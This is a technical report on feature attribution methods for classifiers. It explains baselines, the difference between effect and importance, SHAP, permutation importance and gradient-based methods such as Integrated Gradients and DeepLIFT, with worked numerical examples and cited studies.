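# Feature attribution for classifiers: effect, importance and the limits of explanation

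## What is a feature attribution?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a machine-learning classifier, that people compute to explain the classifier's output. These inputs are usually called features. In a bank's credit model, the features might be income, loan amount and existing debt. In an image classifier they are pixels, and in a spam filter they are words. Roughly, a large number means that the feature mattered a lot, and a number near zero means that it hardly mattered. "Mattered" can mean several things, and different methods measure different ones.

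People want such lists because accurate classifiers are often too complicated to read. A neural network can contain millions of learned weights, and a loan officer could not learn from them why one applicant looks risky. The officer can at least take in a short list of features with numbers beside them. In a survey in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), 55.8% of respondents had used feature attribution, and 23.3% had used the next most common approach, explanation by human concepts (such as "stripes" for a picture of a zebra).

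### Scores and decisions

A classifier is a function that takes features as input and returns a score for each possible class. The score is often an estimated probability, such as a 23% chance that a borrower will default. Some methods use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Log-odds are zero at 50% and have no upper or lower limit, so adding to them never produces an impossible value.

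A decision based on a classifier's score also depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose a bank's classifier gives an applicant a default probability of 0.23, and the bank refuses everyone above 0.20. The applicant gets no loan, but would get one with the same score if the bank raised its threshold to 0.25.

scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page from the manual of a widely used Python library, compares the two steps to forecasting the chance of rain and then deciding whether to take an umbrella. By default the library predicts the positive class when its probability exceeds 0.5, but this is only a convention. Doctors looking for tumours would want a much lower threshold, because a missed cancer costs far more than an unnecessary follow-up test. In an insurance example on the same page, the best threshold comes out at around 0.02.

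The decision can also depend on factors outside the classifier. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that a bank may lend to somebody with a fairly high default probability if the interest rate is high enough. Most attribution methods explain the score. An applicant who asks why the bank refused them and gets an attribution therefore learns why their score was 0.23 rather than lower, which is a slightly different question.

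With more than two classes, a classifier usually chooses the class with the highest score, and each class has its own attribution. The pixels that raise the score for "dog" in a photograph may well lower the score for "cat".

### Attributions, local and global

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an attribution as a vector that divides the credit or blame for a prediction among the features. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example for a loan applicant with an above-average default probability. The size of the loan accounts for an increase of roughly 2.5% in that probability, and every other feature has its own figure. The figures can be negative. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate this with a classifier that predicts flu, where the patient's sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the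 absence of fatigue counts against it. For images, software usually shows the numbers as a heat map over the picture.

The features in the explanation can differ from the ones the classifier uses. A text classifier may turn each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that means nothing to a reader, so Ribeiro and colleagues assign weights to whole words instead. For images, they assign weights to patches of similar neighbouring pixels. This makes the explanation readable but limits what it can express. They give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Because the sepia covers the whole picture, a list of present and absent patches can't express it.

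A local explanation covers one output for one input, while a global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset. The two can disagree without either being wrong. A past bankruptcy may be so rare among applicants that it hardly affects the credit model's overall accuracy, but account for most of the score of the one applicant with one on file.

Nearly all the methods in use are post hoc, meaning that they are applied to a classifier after it has been trained. The alternative is to build a classifier that people can read directly, such as a decision tree with four or five branches. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that a simple model is its own best explanation. It may also be nearly as accurate as a complex one. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods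 for Machine Learning Models*, recommend trying simple models first, and cite studies in credit scoring and medicine where they performed about as well as complex ones. But a claim that a model is readable still needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of attention weights, the numbers some language-processing networks use to weigh the words of a sentence against each other. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this.

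### Baselines and removal

The claim that an income of 40,000 raised somebody's risk score is incomplete without a baseline, the reference input that the method compares with. Take a credit model in which every extra 10,000 of income lowers the default probability by 2 percentage points. Compared with an average applicant who earns 60,000, an income of 40,000 adds 4 points of risk. Compared with the applicants the bank turned down last year, who earned 30,000 on average, the same income subtracts 2 points. The contribution changes sign because the baseline is different, even though the classifier and the applicant are the same.

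In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trace the need for a baseline to the way people assign blame, which is by imagining what would have happened without the cause. They suggest an all-black image as the baseline for pictures and an all-zero embedding for text. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average of the data, an example from the training set, and a blurred copy of the image. A baseline can be a single input or a collection of inputs.

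Many methods address the closely related question of what the classifier would do without a feature. Most classifiers cannot run with an input missing. A credit model that expects twelve numbers, for example, cannot run on eleven. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) therefore describes these methods as simulating removal, and it collects the substitutes they use. Some methods put in a zero or a grey patch. Others blur part of the image, or average the score over many values of the feature taken from real data. A few train a new model without the feature, which removes it completely but takes more computation and, strictly speaking, tells you about the new model. The substitutes do not all work equally well. Covert and colleagues note that blurring leaves large smooth objects such as mountains visible, so the classifier can still use them.

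The meaning of "baseline" is not quite standard. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) uses it for the replacement procedure, such as adding noise or filling in a region, which this report calls "removal". The table gives an example of each term for three kinds of data.

| Term | Loan applications | Photographs | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Income +4 points, loan amount +3, years in job −1 | A heat map over the pixels | A weight for each word of an email |
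| Local explanation | Why one applicant scored 0.23 | Why one photo scored high for "dog" | Why one email scored high for spam |
| Global explanation | How far accuracy depends on income across all applicants | How far accuracy depends on the background across a test set | Which words a spam filter depends on across a year of email |
| Post hoc explanation | Shuffling the income column and rerunning a finished credit model | Measuring how a trained network's score reacts to each pixel | Deleting words and rerunning a finished filter |
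| Baseline | The average applicant | An all-black image | An embedding of zeros |
| Removal | Averaging over other applicants' incomes | Greying out a patch | Setting a word's count to zero |

### A short history

The oldest method still widely used is global. In *Random Forests* (2001), Breiman introduced a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, and conceded that nobody could make sense of such a forest by looking at it. He therefore shuffled the values of one variable among the examples and measured how much the error rose. With data on 435 members of the US Congress and their votes on 16 issues, shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error in predicting a member's party. Local methods for deep networks became popular with the saliency maps of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which rank the pixels of an image by how strongly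 a small change in each would affect the class score. Baehrens and colleagues had published a similar technique for other classifiers in 2010. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input and works for any classifier. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and showed that six earlier methods shared a single mathematical form. The same year, Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes of the score along a path from the baseline to the input. By 2020 Covert and colleagues could count 26 methods just among those based on removal.

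### Faithfulness and stability

One way to compare the many attribution methods is by faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, meaning how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have one without the other, and they suggest that the worst case may be a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend. They think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, because any summary of a complicated model leaves something out, so they prefer to measure how faithful a method is on a given task.

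Stability is the degree to which an attribution stays the same under changes that should not matter. For example, LIME uses random samples, so running it again with a new random seed can change the attribution even though the classifier and the input are the same. Stability does not guarantee faithfulness, since a program that printed the same list for every input would be perfectly stable but useless.

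### What people want to know

The most common question is why the classifier gave this output. *Questioning the AI* (2020) reports interviews with people working on AI products about what their users wanted explained, and this was often the top question. Users tended to ask it when something surprised them, and they usually meant "why this and not what I expected?"

That quickly leads to the question of what would change the output. One of the interviewees described a LIME explanation that attributed a forecast that a pair of trousers would not sell to their boot cut. She wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done any better, which LIME could not show. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe the same problem in credit decisions. If income and loan amount have the two largest weights in the explanation of a refusal, the applicant still cannot tell whether changing one of them would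 be enough, or whether even changing both would fail. For similar reasons, *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) treats "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to" as separate types of explanation. For "what if", *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) recommends different tools, which plot the prediction as one feature varies.

Developers and auditors tend to care less about a single case. They ask which inputs the classifier relies on in general, as Breiman did with the Congress votes, and whether it uses something it should not. Attributions have had some success with the last question. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME then showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the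 message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure had not revealed this problem. It is harder to use an attribution to rule out such a problem, because a forbidden feature can get a zero while some other feature carries the same information.

We cannot answer all of these questions with one number per feature, however carefully we compute it. In the earlier example, the applicant's income of 40,000 adds 4 points of risk compared with the average of 60,000. In one credit model, risk might fall steadily as income rises, so a raise of 5,000 would lower it by a point. In another, risk might stay flat up to 60,000 and then drop by 4 points at once, so the same raise would change nothing. Income contributes 4 points in both models, but an applicant deciding whether to ask for a raise needs to know which one the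 bank uses.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think the problem affects the whole field. They argue that the popular methods do not address well-defined problems, so nobody can check whether their answers are correct. Molnar and colleagues find the existing methods more useful, but want people to decide what question they are asking before they choose a method. They mainly distinguish methods that measure a feature's effect on the output from methods that measure its importance, either to the model's accuracy or to the spread of its outputs.

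## How does a feature's effect differ from its importance?

Molnar and colleagues define a feature's effect as the direction and size of the change in a model's output when the feature's value changes. Its importance is its contribution to the model's performance or to the variance (spread) of its output. For a credit model, "every extra 10,000 of income lowers the default probability by 2 points" describes an effect, while "if we scrambled the income column, the model would misjudge 300 more borrowers a year" describes importance. You can't work out the number of misjudged borrowers from the 2-point change, or whether a high income raises or lowers the risk from the number of misjudged borrowers.

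Effects come in two main forms. Sensitivity is the slope of the score with respect to the feature at a given input. A contribution is the feature's signed share of the gap between the score at that input and the score at the baseline. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) show the difference with a small neural network trained on an outcome equal to X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise. The slope for X₁ was close to 1 at every input, as expected for a linear term, but the contribution of X₁ varied between inputs because it grows with the distance between X₁ and its baseline.

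Importance needs a qualifier too, because a feature can make the scores vary widely without making them more accurate. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) define importance by performance alone. They treat variance-based measures as a separate branch because these use only the model's outputs, never the true labels.

### Which methods measure which

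Molnar and colleagues group the popular methods that work with any model into effect and importance methods, and into local and global ones. The table uses their grouping and adds each method's output.

| Method | Measures | Covers | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual conditional expectation (ICE) | Effect | One input | A curve of the score as one feature varies |
| LIME | Effect | One input | The weights of a simple model fitted around the input |
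| Counterfactuals | Effect | One input | A changed input that gets a different output |
| Shapley values and SHAP | Effect | One input | Each feature's contribution to the score |
| Partial dependence plot (PDP) | Effect | Whole dataset | The average score as one feature varies |
| Accumulated local effects (ALE) | Effect | Whole dataset | Small changes in the score, added up along a feature's range |
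| Individual conditional importance (ICI) | Importance | One input | The change in the error on one example as a feature varies |
| Partial importance (PI) | Importance | Whole dataset | The average of the ICI curves |
| Permutation feature importance (PFI) | Importance | Whole dataset | The rise in error after shuffling a feature |
| SAGE | Importance | Whole dataset | Each feature's share of the model's performance |

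The distinction between effect and importance is separate from the one between local and global methods, although most of the local methods here measure effects and the best-known global ones measure importance. A partial dependence plot, for example, is global but measures an effect. It can show that predicted risk falls with income across all applicants, but not whether income improves the predictions.

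The importance methods in the table all measure importance to performance. Statisticians have long measured importance to the spread of the outputs with Sobol' indices, which divide the variance of a model's output among its features. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, classify these as "global sensitivity", where "sensitivity" does not mean a slope.

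*Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) uses the words differently again. It defines a feature's importance in a linear model as its weight, and calls the feature's Shapley value its "influence". In the paper's example of a student's average grade, a course's importance is the number of credits it carries, and its influence depends on how the student did in it compared with other students. This usage is nearly the opposite of that of Molnar and colleagues, who would count a weight as an effect. A reader who meets the phrase "feature importance" in a paper or a software manual therefore has to look up the formula to know what it means.

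### A worked example

These measures can differ even for a very small classifier. Suppose its score, in log-odds, is 3a + b + c, where the three features are independent and have a mean of 0. Their standard deviations, which measure how far values typically lie from the mean, are 0.1 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c. The true log-odds are 3a + b, so c is pure noise. The model gives c weight by mistake, as models do when a meaningless column happens to line up with the labels in a small training set.

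The input a = 0.1, b = 0, c = 1 gets a score of 1.3. The baseline is the average input, which gets a score of 0.

| Measure | a | b | c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score | 3 | 1 | 1 | a, then b and c level |
| Contribution at this input | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | c, a, b |
| Share of the score's variance | 0.09 | 4 | 1 | b, c, a |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 0.18 | 8 | 0 | b, a, c |

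No two rows put the features in the same order, although all the arithmetic is exact and the model could hardly be simpler.

The slopes are the coefficients in the formula. Feature a ranks first by slope, but this depends on the units. If we recorded a in units a tenth of the size, its values would be ten times larger, its slope would drop to 0.3, and it would rank last. Nothing else in the table would change. Comparing the slopes of an income in euros and an age in years is meaningless for the same reason.

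In a linear model like this one, a feature's contribution is its slope times its distance from its mean. This gives 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for a, 1 for c, and 0 for b, whose value is exactly its mean. The contributions add up to 1.3, the whole gap between this input's score and the average input's score. Koenen and Wright warn that a feature with a large coefficient can matter a great deal over the whole dataset and still have a contribution near zero at an input where its value is close to the baseline, as b's is here. They conclude that you can't rank features by importance from the contributions at a single input.

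To find each feature's contribution to the variance, we multiply the square of its slope by the square of its standard deviation, so a contributes 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 and b contributes 1 × 4 = 4. The total is 4.09, and b accounts for 98% of it. Despite its steep slope, a contributes little because it barely varies. We can split the variance this way only because the features are independent and the formula adds them. With real data, a feature may explain variance mainly in combination with others. When Fumagalli and colleagues analysed a model of Californian house prices, median income explained almost none of the variance by itself, but a lot together with latitude and longitude.

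The last row compares the score with the true log-odds, which are unknown in practice, so real studies use the labels instead. The model's error on any input is c, and c² averages 1, so the mean squared error is 1 before any shuffling. Shuffling a gives each input the value of a from some other input. The difference between two independent draws of a has a variance of 2 × 0.01, which the slope multiplies by 9, so the mean squared error rises by 0.18. The same calculation for b gives a rise of 8. Shuffling c replaces each noise value with another of the same spread, so the mean squared error stays at 1. On average, shuffling c would leave any other measure of performance unchanged too, because c is unrelated to the label and the other features.

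A rise of zero may even flatter c, since the model would do better without it. We can see this with the framework of Fumagalli and colleagues, who derive all three kinds of explanation from one function. For any set S of features, F_S is the score with those features held at their values and the rest averaged out. They then use:

- the value of F_S at one input, for a local explanation
- the variance of F_S over the data, for importance to the spread
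- minus the expected loss of F_S, for importance to performance.

In our example, F is 0 for every input when we know no features, and its squared error against 3a + b is 0.09 + 4 = 4.09. If we know only c, F equals c and the error rises to 5.09, so c contributes −1 to performance. The same calculation gives 0.09 for a and 4 for b. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) introduced SAGE, which divides a model's predictive power among its features by the rule that SHAP applies to a single score. These three contributions are therefore also the model's SAGE values.

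These numbers match the variance row except for the minus sign. Feature c does move the scores as much as its share of the variance indicates, but all of that movement is error.

### Adding a threshold

Suppose the classifier accepts an input when the log-odds are above 0.5, a probability of about 62%. Our input has log-odds of 1.3, so the classifier accepts it.

If we reset c to its mean of 0, the score falls to 0.3 and the decision flips. Yet c has no importance for accuracy, because it pushes some inputs over the threshold and keeps others below it in a way that is unrelated to the correct label. Shuffling c would change which inputs are misclassified, but on average not how many. The person this input describes might well care that a meaningless column got them accepted.

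Lowering b from 0 to −2 also flips the decision, since the score drops to −0.7. This is a change of one standard deviation, so plenty of inputs have such a value. But b's contribution is zero, which means only that its current value equals the baseline value. It does not predict the effect of another value.

Feature a has the steepest slope, but resetting it to its mean leaves a score of 1.0, which is still a yes. To flip the decision by itself, a feature has to lower the score by 0.8. Feature a would have to fall by 0.27, nearly three of its standard deviations, whereas b would have to change by less than half of one of its own. So b could most easily have changed the outcome, even though it is the only feature with a contribution of zero.

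### A model that learned only noise

Molnar and colleagues simulated data with 20 random features, all of them, like c, unrelated to the target. The best possible model for such data predicts the average target every time. They fitted a model with the default settings of xgboost, a popular program that builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. (The model predicted a number rather than a class, but this doesn't affect the argument.) There was little training data, and the model overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental patterns that would not recur in new data.

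Ranking the features by average SHAP value revealed which ones the trees had used. When they were ranked by permutation importance, measured on held-out test data, all 20 features came out as irrelevant.

Both results are correct. The trees split on those features, so changing a feature's value changes the prediction. Shuffling the values doesn't make the predictions less accurate because they had no predictive value in the first place. But a reader who saw only the permutation chart might think the model ignores its inputs, and one who saw only the SHAP chart might think the features predict the target. Either reader could have caught the problem by checking the test error, because a model overfitted to pure noise has a higher test error than one that always predicts the average.

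How often this matters outside a simulation depends on how badly models overfit. When a model predicts well on new data, most of the features it uses heavily also improve its accuracy, so the two charts tend to look more alike. They can still differ for individual features, as they do for c.

### Is average SHAP a measure of importance?

SHAP gives each feature a contribution for one input at a time. To summarize a whole dataset in a single chart, people usually drop the minus signs before averaging, because contributions that SHAP measures against the average prediction would otherwise tend to cancel out. Most people call the resulting average size a feature's "importance". According to *φ-Table* (2025), ranking features this way is still the common way to report SHAP results for a whole dataset, although it leaves out the direction of the effects and how uncertain they are. *How to safely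 discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists examples of this practice from many sciences and notes that researchers often go on to drop the features with the lowest averages.

Molnar and colleagues put SHAP among the effect methods in their table, then write of "the SHAP importance" a page later. That name is defensible, because their own definition allows importance to the variance of the output, and the average size of a contribution is a measure of spread, though it is not the variance itself. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that in a linear model of log-odds this average is proportional to the slope times the standard deviation. In our example, if the features follow a normal distribution, the averages are 0.24 for a, 1.60 for b and 0.80 for c. This is the same order as in the variance row, but the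 proportions are less extreme because the contributions are not squared. Ewald and colleagues likewise list the SHAP summary plot alongside the variance-based importance measures.

The objection is that most readers take "importance" to mean importance for accuracy, but SHAP values are computed without the true labels. In our example, the noise feature c gets 30% of the total. A scientist who concluded from this that c helps predict the outcome would be wrong.

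Something similar happened with real data in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (González, 2026). The task was to predict which mutated protein fragments from tumours would provoke an immune response, so that those fragments could be used in a personalised cancer vaccine. The dataset had only 199 fragments, from 173 genes. González trained twelve types of classifier. In the five types that learn a separate weight for every gene, the fragment's gene accounted for 68.7% to 81.7% of the total average SHAP value. González then retrained all twelve without this feature. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, went from 0.719 to 0.714, so the gene had contributed almost nothing to it.

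González tested where the large SHAP values came from by shuffling the genes among the fragments, refitting the models and computing SHAP again. In four of the five types, the shuffled column got almost the same share as the real one. With 173 genes for 199 fragments, a model can learn a gene's weight from a single example. Because González computed SHAP on the training data, the model then applies that weight to the same example it learned it from.

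González describes this as a case where SHAP fails, but also says that SHAP and retraining measure different things, which seems to me more accurate. The classifiers gave the genes large weights, and the SHAP values correctly reflected that. The mistake was to infer that a gene predicts the immune response because the scores depend on it.

The check with shuffled genes also has limits. In the most accurate of the twelve types, no feature got a larger share than its shuffled copy. This was true even of the HLA type (the variant of the molecule that displays the fragment to the immune system), although removing it along with the gene lowered that classifier's balanced accuracy from 0.713 to 0.649.

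A low average can also mislead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two features on data that lie on a ring. The function varies with the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. This can happen because SHAP mixes feature values from different data points, and many of the mixtures fall off the ring, where the function's values can be chosen to make the sums cancel. They needed an optimisation program to find such a function, so ordinary models may rarely behave like this. They also prove that if you shuffle every column separately before computing the SHAP values, a low average does justify dropping the feature.

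On balance, average SHAP is a fair measure of how much a model's scores depend on a feature, but a poor measure of how much the model's accuracy depends on it. "Average size of contribution" would be a clearer label for the chart.

### Choosing a measure

Feature contributions explain why an applicant's score is higher than average. The slope for income estimates how a small raise would change the score, but for a larger change it is safer to run the model again with the new income.

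A hospital that wants to know whether a blood test helps its model predict a disease needs to measure the test's importance for performance, and Molnar and colleagues recommend doing this on unseen data. If the hospital plans to stop doing the test, it should also retrain the model without the test results, as González did with the gene. Shuffling a column shows how much the current model depends on it, but a new model may get the same information from other columns.

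Performance is the wrong measure for an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a forbidden feature, because a model can use a feature heavily without performing any better. Molnar and colleagues suggest average SHAP for this purpose. Slopes can also help, because the slope of a straight line, unlike a contribution, does not fall to zero when the feature is at its average. In simulations by Koenen and Wright where only half of 20 features affected the outcome, a neural network's slopes were useless as contributions, but when the effects were linear, they almost perfectly identified the features that mattered.

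Researchers often have more than one of these questions, and they can report more than one measure. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of games in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot, reports permutation importance for predictive performance on new data, with 30 shuffles per feature to show the uncertainty. It also reports SHAP values for the size and direction of each feature's effect on the prediction.

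## What do gradient-based attributions measure?

The gradient of a classifier's score is the list of its slopes, one for each feature. Training a neural network already involves computing similar slopes, so standard software can find the gradient for every pixel of an image in one backward pass. Many attribution methods start from the gradient. They all measure effects, but some measure sensitivity and others measure contributions relative to several baselines.

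### The gradient and SmoothGrad

The simplest attribution for feature i is the slope ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the score of the class we want to explain. Saliency maps often show the size of the slope without its sign. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) explains that this can suit photographs because brightening a ball's pixels may raise the score for "ball" if the ball is white on a dark background, but lower it if the ball is dark on a bright one.

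Gradient maps tend to look noisy, with bright dots scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the dots appear because the gradient fluctuates with tiny changes in the input, though they may instead mark pixels that the network uses. To test this, they moved gradually from one photograph to a copy with so little added noise that a person could not tell the two apart. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the gradient for a single pixel changed a lot. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies made little difference. They judged the maps by eye, since nobody knew what a correct map would look like.

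Sarpong and Commey point out that SmoothGrad's average gradient is exactly the gradient of a smoothed classifier, whose score for an input is the average score of the input's noisy copies. SmoothGrad therefore measures the sensitivity of a slightly different function from the classifier in use. If the software drops the gradients' signs before averaging, as it often does for images, the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed classifier.

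### Gradient times input and LRP

Multiplying the slope by the feature's value, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ, turns a sensitivity into an estimate of a contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a forecast of somebody's capital, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where the person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show where to put the next dollar. The products, $105,000 and $10,000, show where the total of $115,000 comes from. (Ancona and colleagues call the slopes "local" and the products "global", although both concern a single input.)

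Gradient times input gives each feature's contribution compared with an input of all zeros, and zero is often an arbitrary choice. Suppose a patient has a temperature of 37 °C and the score rises by 0.5 per degree. Gradient times input gives 18.5. If the same model used Fahrenheit, the temperature would be 98.6 °F and the result would be 27.4. Nobody has a body temperature of zero on either scale. In images, zero usually means black, so gradient times input always gives a black pixel zero. As Smilkov and colleagues note, the method could never highlight a black ball on a white background.

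Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the score at the output and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) gives the basic rule. Unit i gets the fraction xᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ of unit j's share, where xᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection, and zⱼ is the total input to unit j, including a constant called the bias. For example, a unit that supplies 2 out of a total input of 3 gets two thirds of the share.

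LRP's basic rule follows a different procedure from gradient times input, but Ancona and colleagues proved that the two give exactly the same numbers whenever the network's only nonlinear units are ReLUs. These very common units pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. In such networks, LRP has the same implicit baseline of zero. With some other types of unit, the basic rule failed to produce meaningful attributions, because the ratios it uses can become huge when a unit's total input is close to zero. Later variants of LRP use other rules, some of which give positive and negative shares different weights.

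### When the score levels off

Contributions based on the slope at a single point are misleading when the score has levelled off, or saturated. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises steadily until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0 to 1.

The outputs of real classifiers level off too. A probability p changes with the log-odds at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.001 when p is 99.9%. The gradient of the probability is therefore close to zero for the most confident predictions. Explaining the log-odds instead avoids this particular problem, but units inside the network can also level off.

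Integrated Gradients uses the slopes along the whole line from a baseline b to the input x:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The attribution is the feature's distance from its baseline value multiplied by the average slope along the line. In the example, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2, so the average slope is 0.5 and the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at several points. With a single point at the input and a baseline of zero, this is gradient times input. With five evenly spaced points, our example gives 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the contributions add up to the difference between the scores for the input and the baseline.

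*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which gets a similar result from one backward pass. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and the baseline, and replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In our example, the input to the ReLU, 1 − x, goes from 1 to −1 and its output goes from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5. The connections before and after the ReLU both have a weight of −1, so multiplying the ratio by both weights leaves it at 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 from the baseline again gives a contribution of 1.

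The table includes expected gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines.

| Method | What it computes | Result at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope at the input | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Average slope over noisy copies | 0.16 (noise with a standard deviation of 1) |
| Gradient times input | Slope × value | 0 |
| LRP, basic rule | Score passed back in proportion to each unit's input | 0 |
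| DeepLIFT | Distance from the baseline × ratios of changes | 1 (baseline 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | Distance from the baseline × average slope on the way | 1 (baseline 0) |
| Expected gradients | Integrated Gradients averaged over baselines from the data | 0.25 (data spread evenly from 0 to 2) |

The gradient of 0 correctly shows that a slightly larger or smaller x would not change the score. If we want to know how much of the score is due to x being 2 instead of 0, the right answer is the 1 from Integrated Gradients, and the 0 from gradient times input is wrong.

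Removing features one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network with two inputs whose output is their sum, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, so each appears to contribute nothing. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zeros, assigns 0.5 to each. These attributions add up to the full output, but they would mislead someone who expected setting one input to 0 to halve the output.

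### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would reliably distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. They argued instead from axioms, properties that any good method should have, and proved that Integrated Gradients has all of these:

- **Completeness:** the contributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline.
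- **Sensitivity (a):** if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a nonzero contribution.
- **Sensitivity (b):** a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
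- **Symmetry preservation:** two features get equal contributions if swapping them never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline.

Despite the name, the gradient fails sensitivity (a), as the example of saturation showed. DeepLIFT passes it but fails implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

- max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
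- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two networks always give the same output, which is 1 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in both. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 in one network but 2 and −1 in the other. Two people who trained networks with identical behaviour could therefore get different explanations from DeepLIFT. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same criticism of LRP, but the criticism can't apply to LRP's basic rule in ReLU networks, because there it equals gradient times input.

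They also proved that, among methods that add up slopes along a single path, only Integrated Gradients, which uses a straight line, preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the same method from other sets of axioms. But Sundararajan and colleagues concede that averaging over several paths can also satisfy all their axioms. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁. Shapley values, which the next section explains, give each feature half. The researchers call preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective".

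### Choosing a baseline

The axioms do not specify which baseline to use. In the saturation example, x has a contribution of 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with any baseline of 1 or more. With several features, the baseline also changes how the total is divided among them. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the score x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients attributes half of the score to each feature when the baseline is (0, 0), but all of it to x₂ when the baseline is (1, 0), because x₁ is then the same in the baseline and the input.

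Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. This works well for white digits on a black background. For photographs, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) object in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* that a black baseline can never show that black pixels matter, a flaw it shares with gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues advise people to ask what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they got sensible results by shuffling the letters of the original sequence and averaging over several shuffles.

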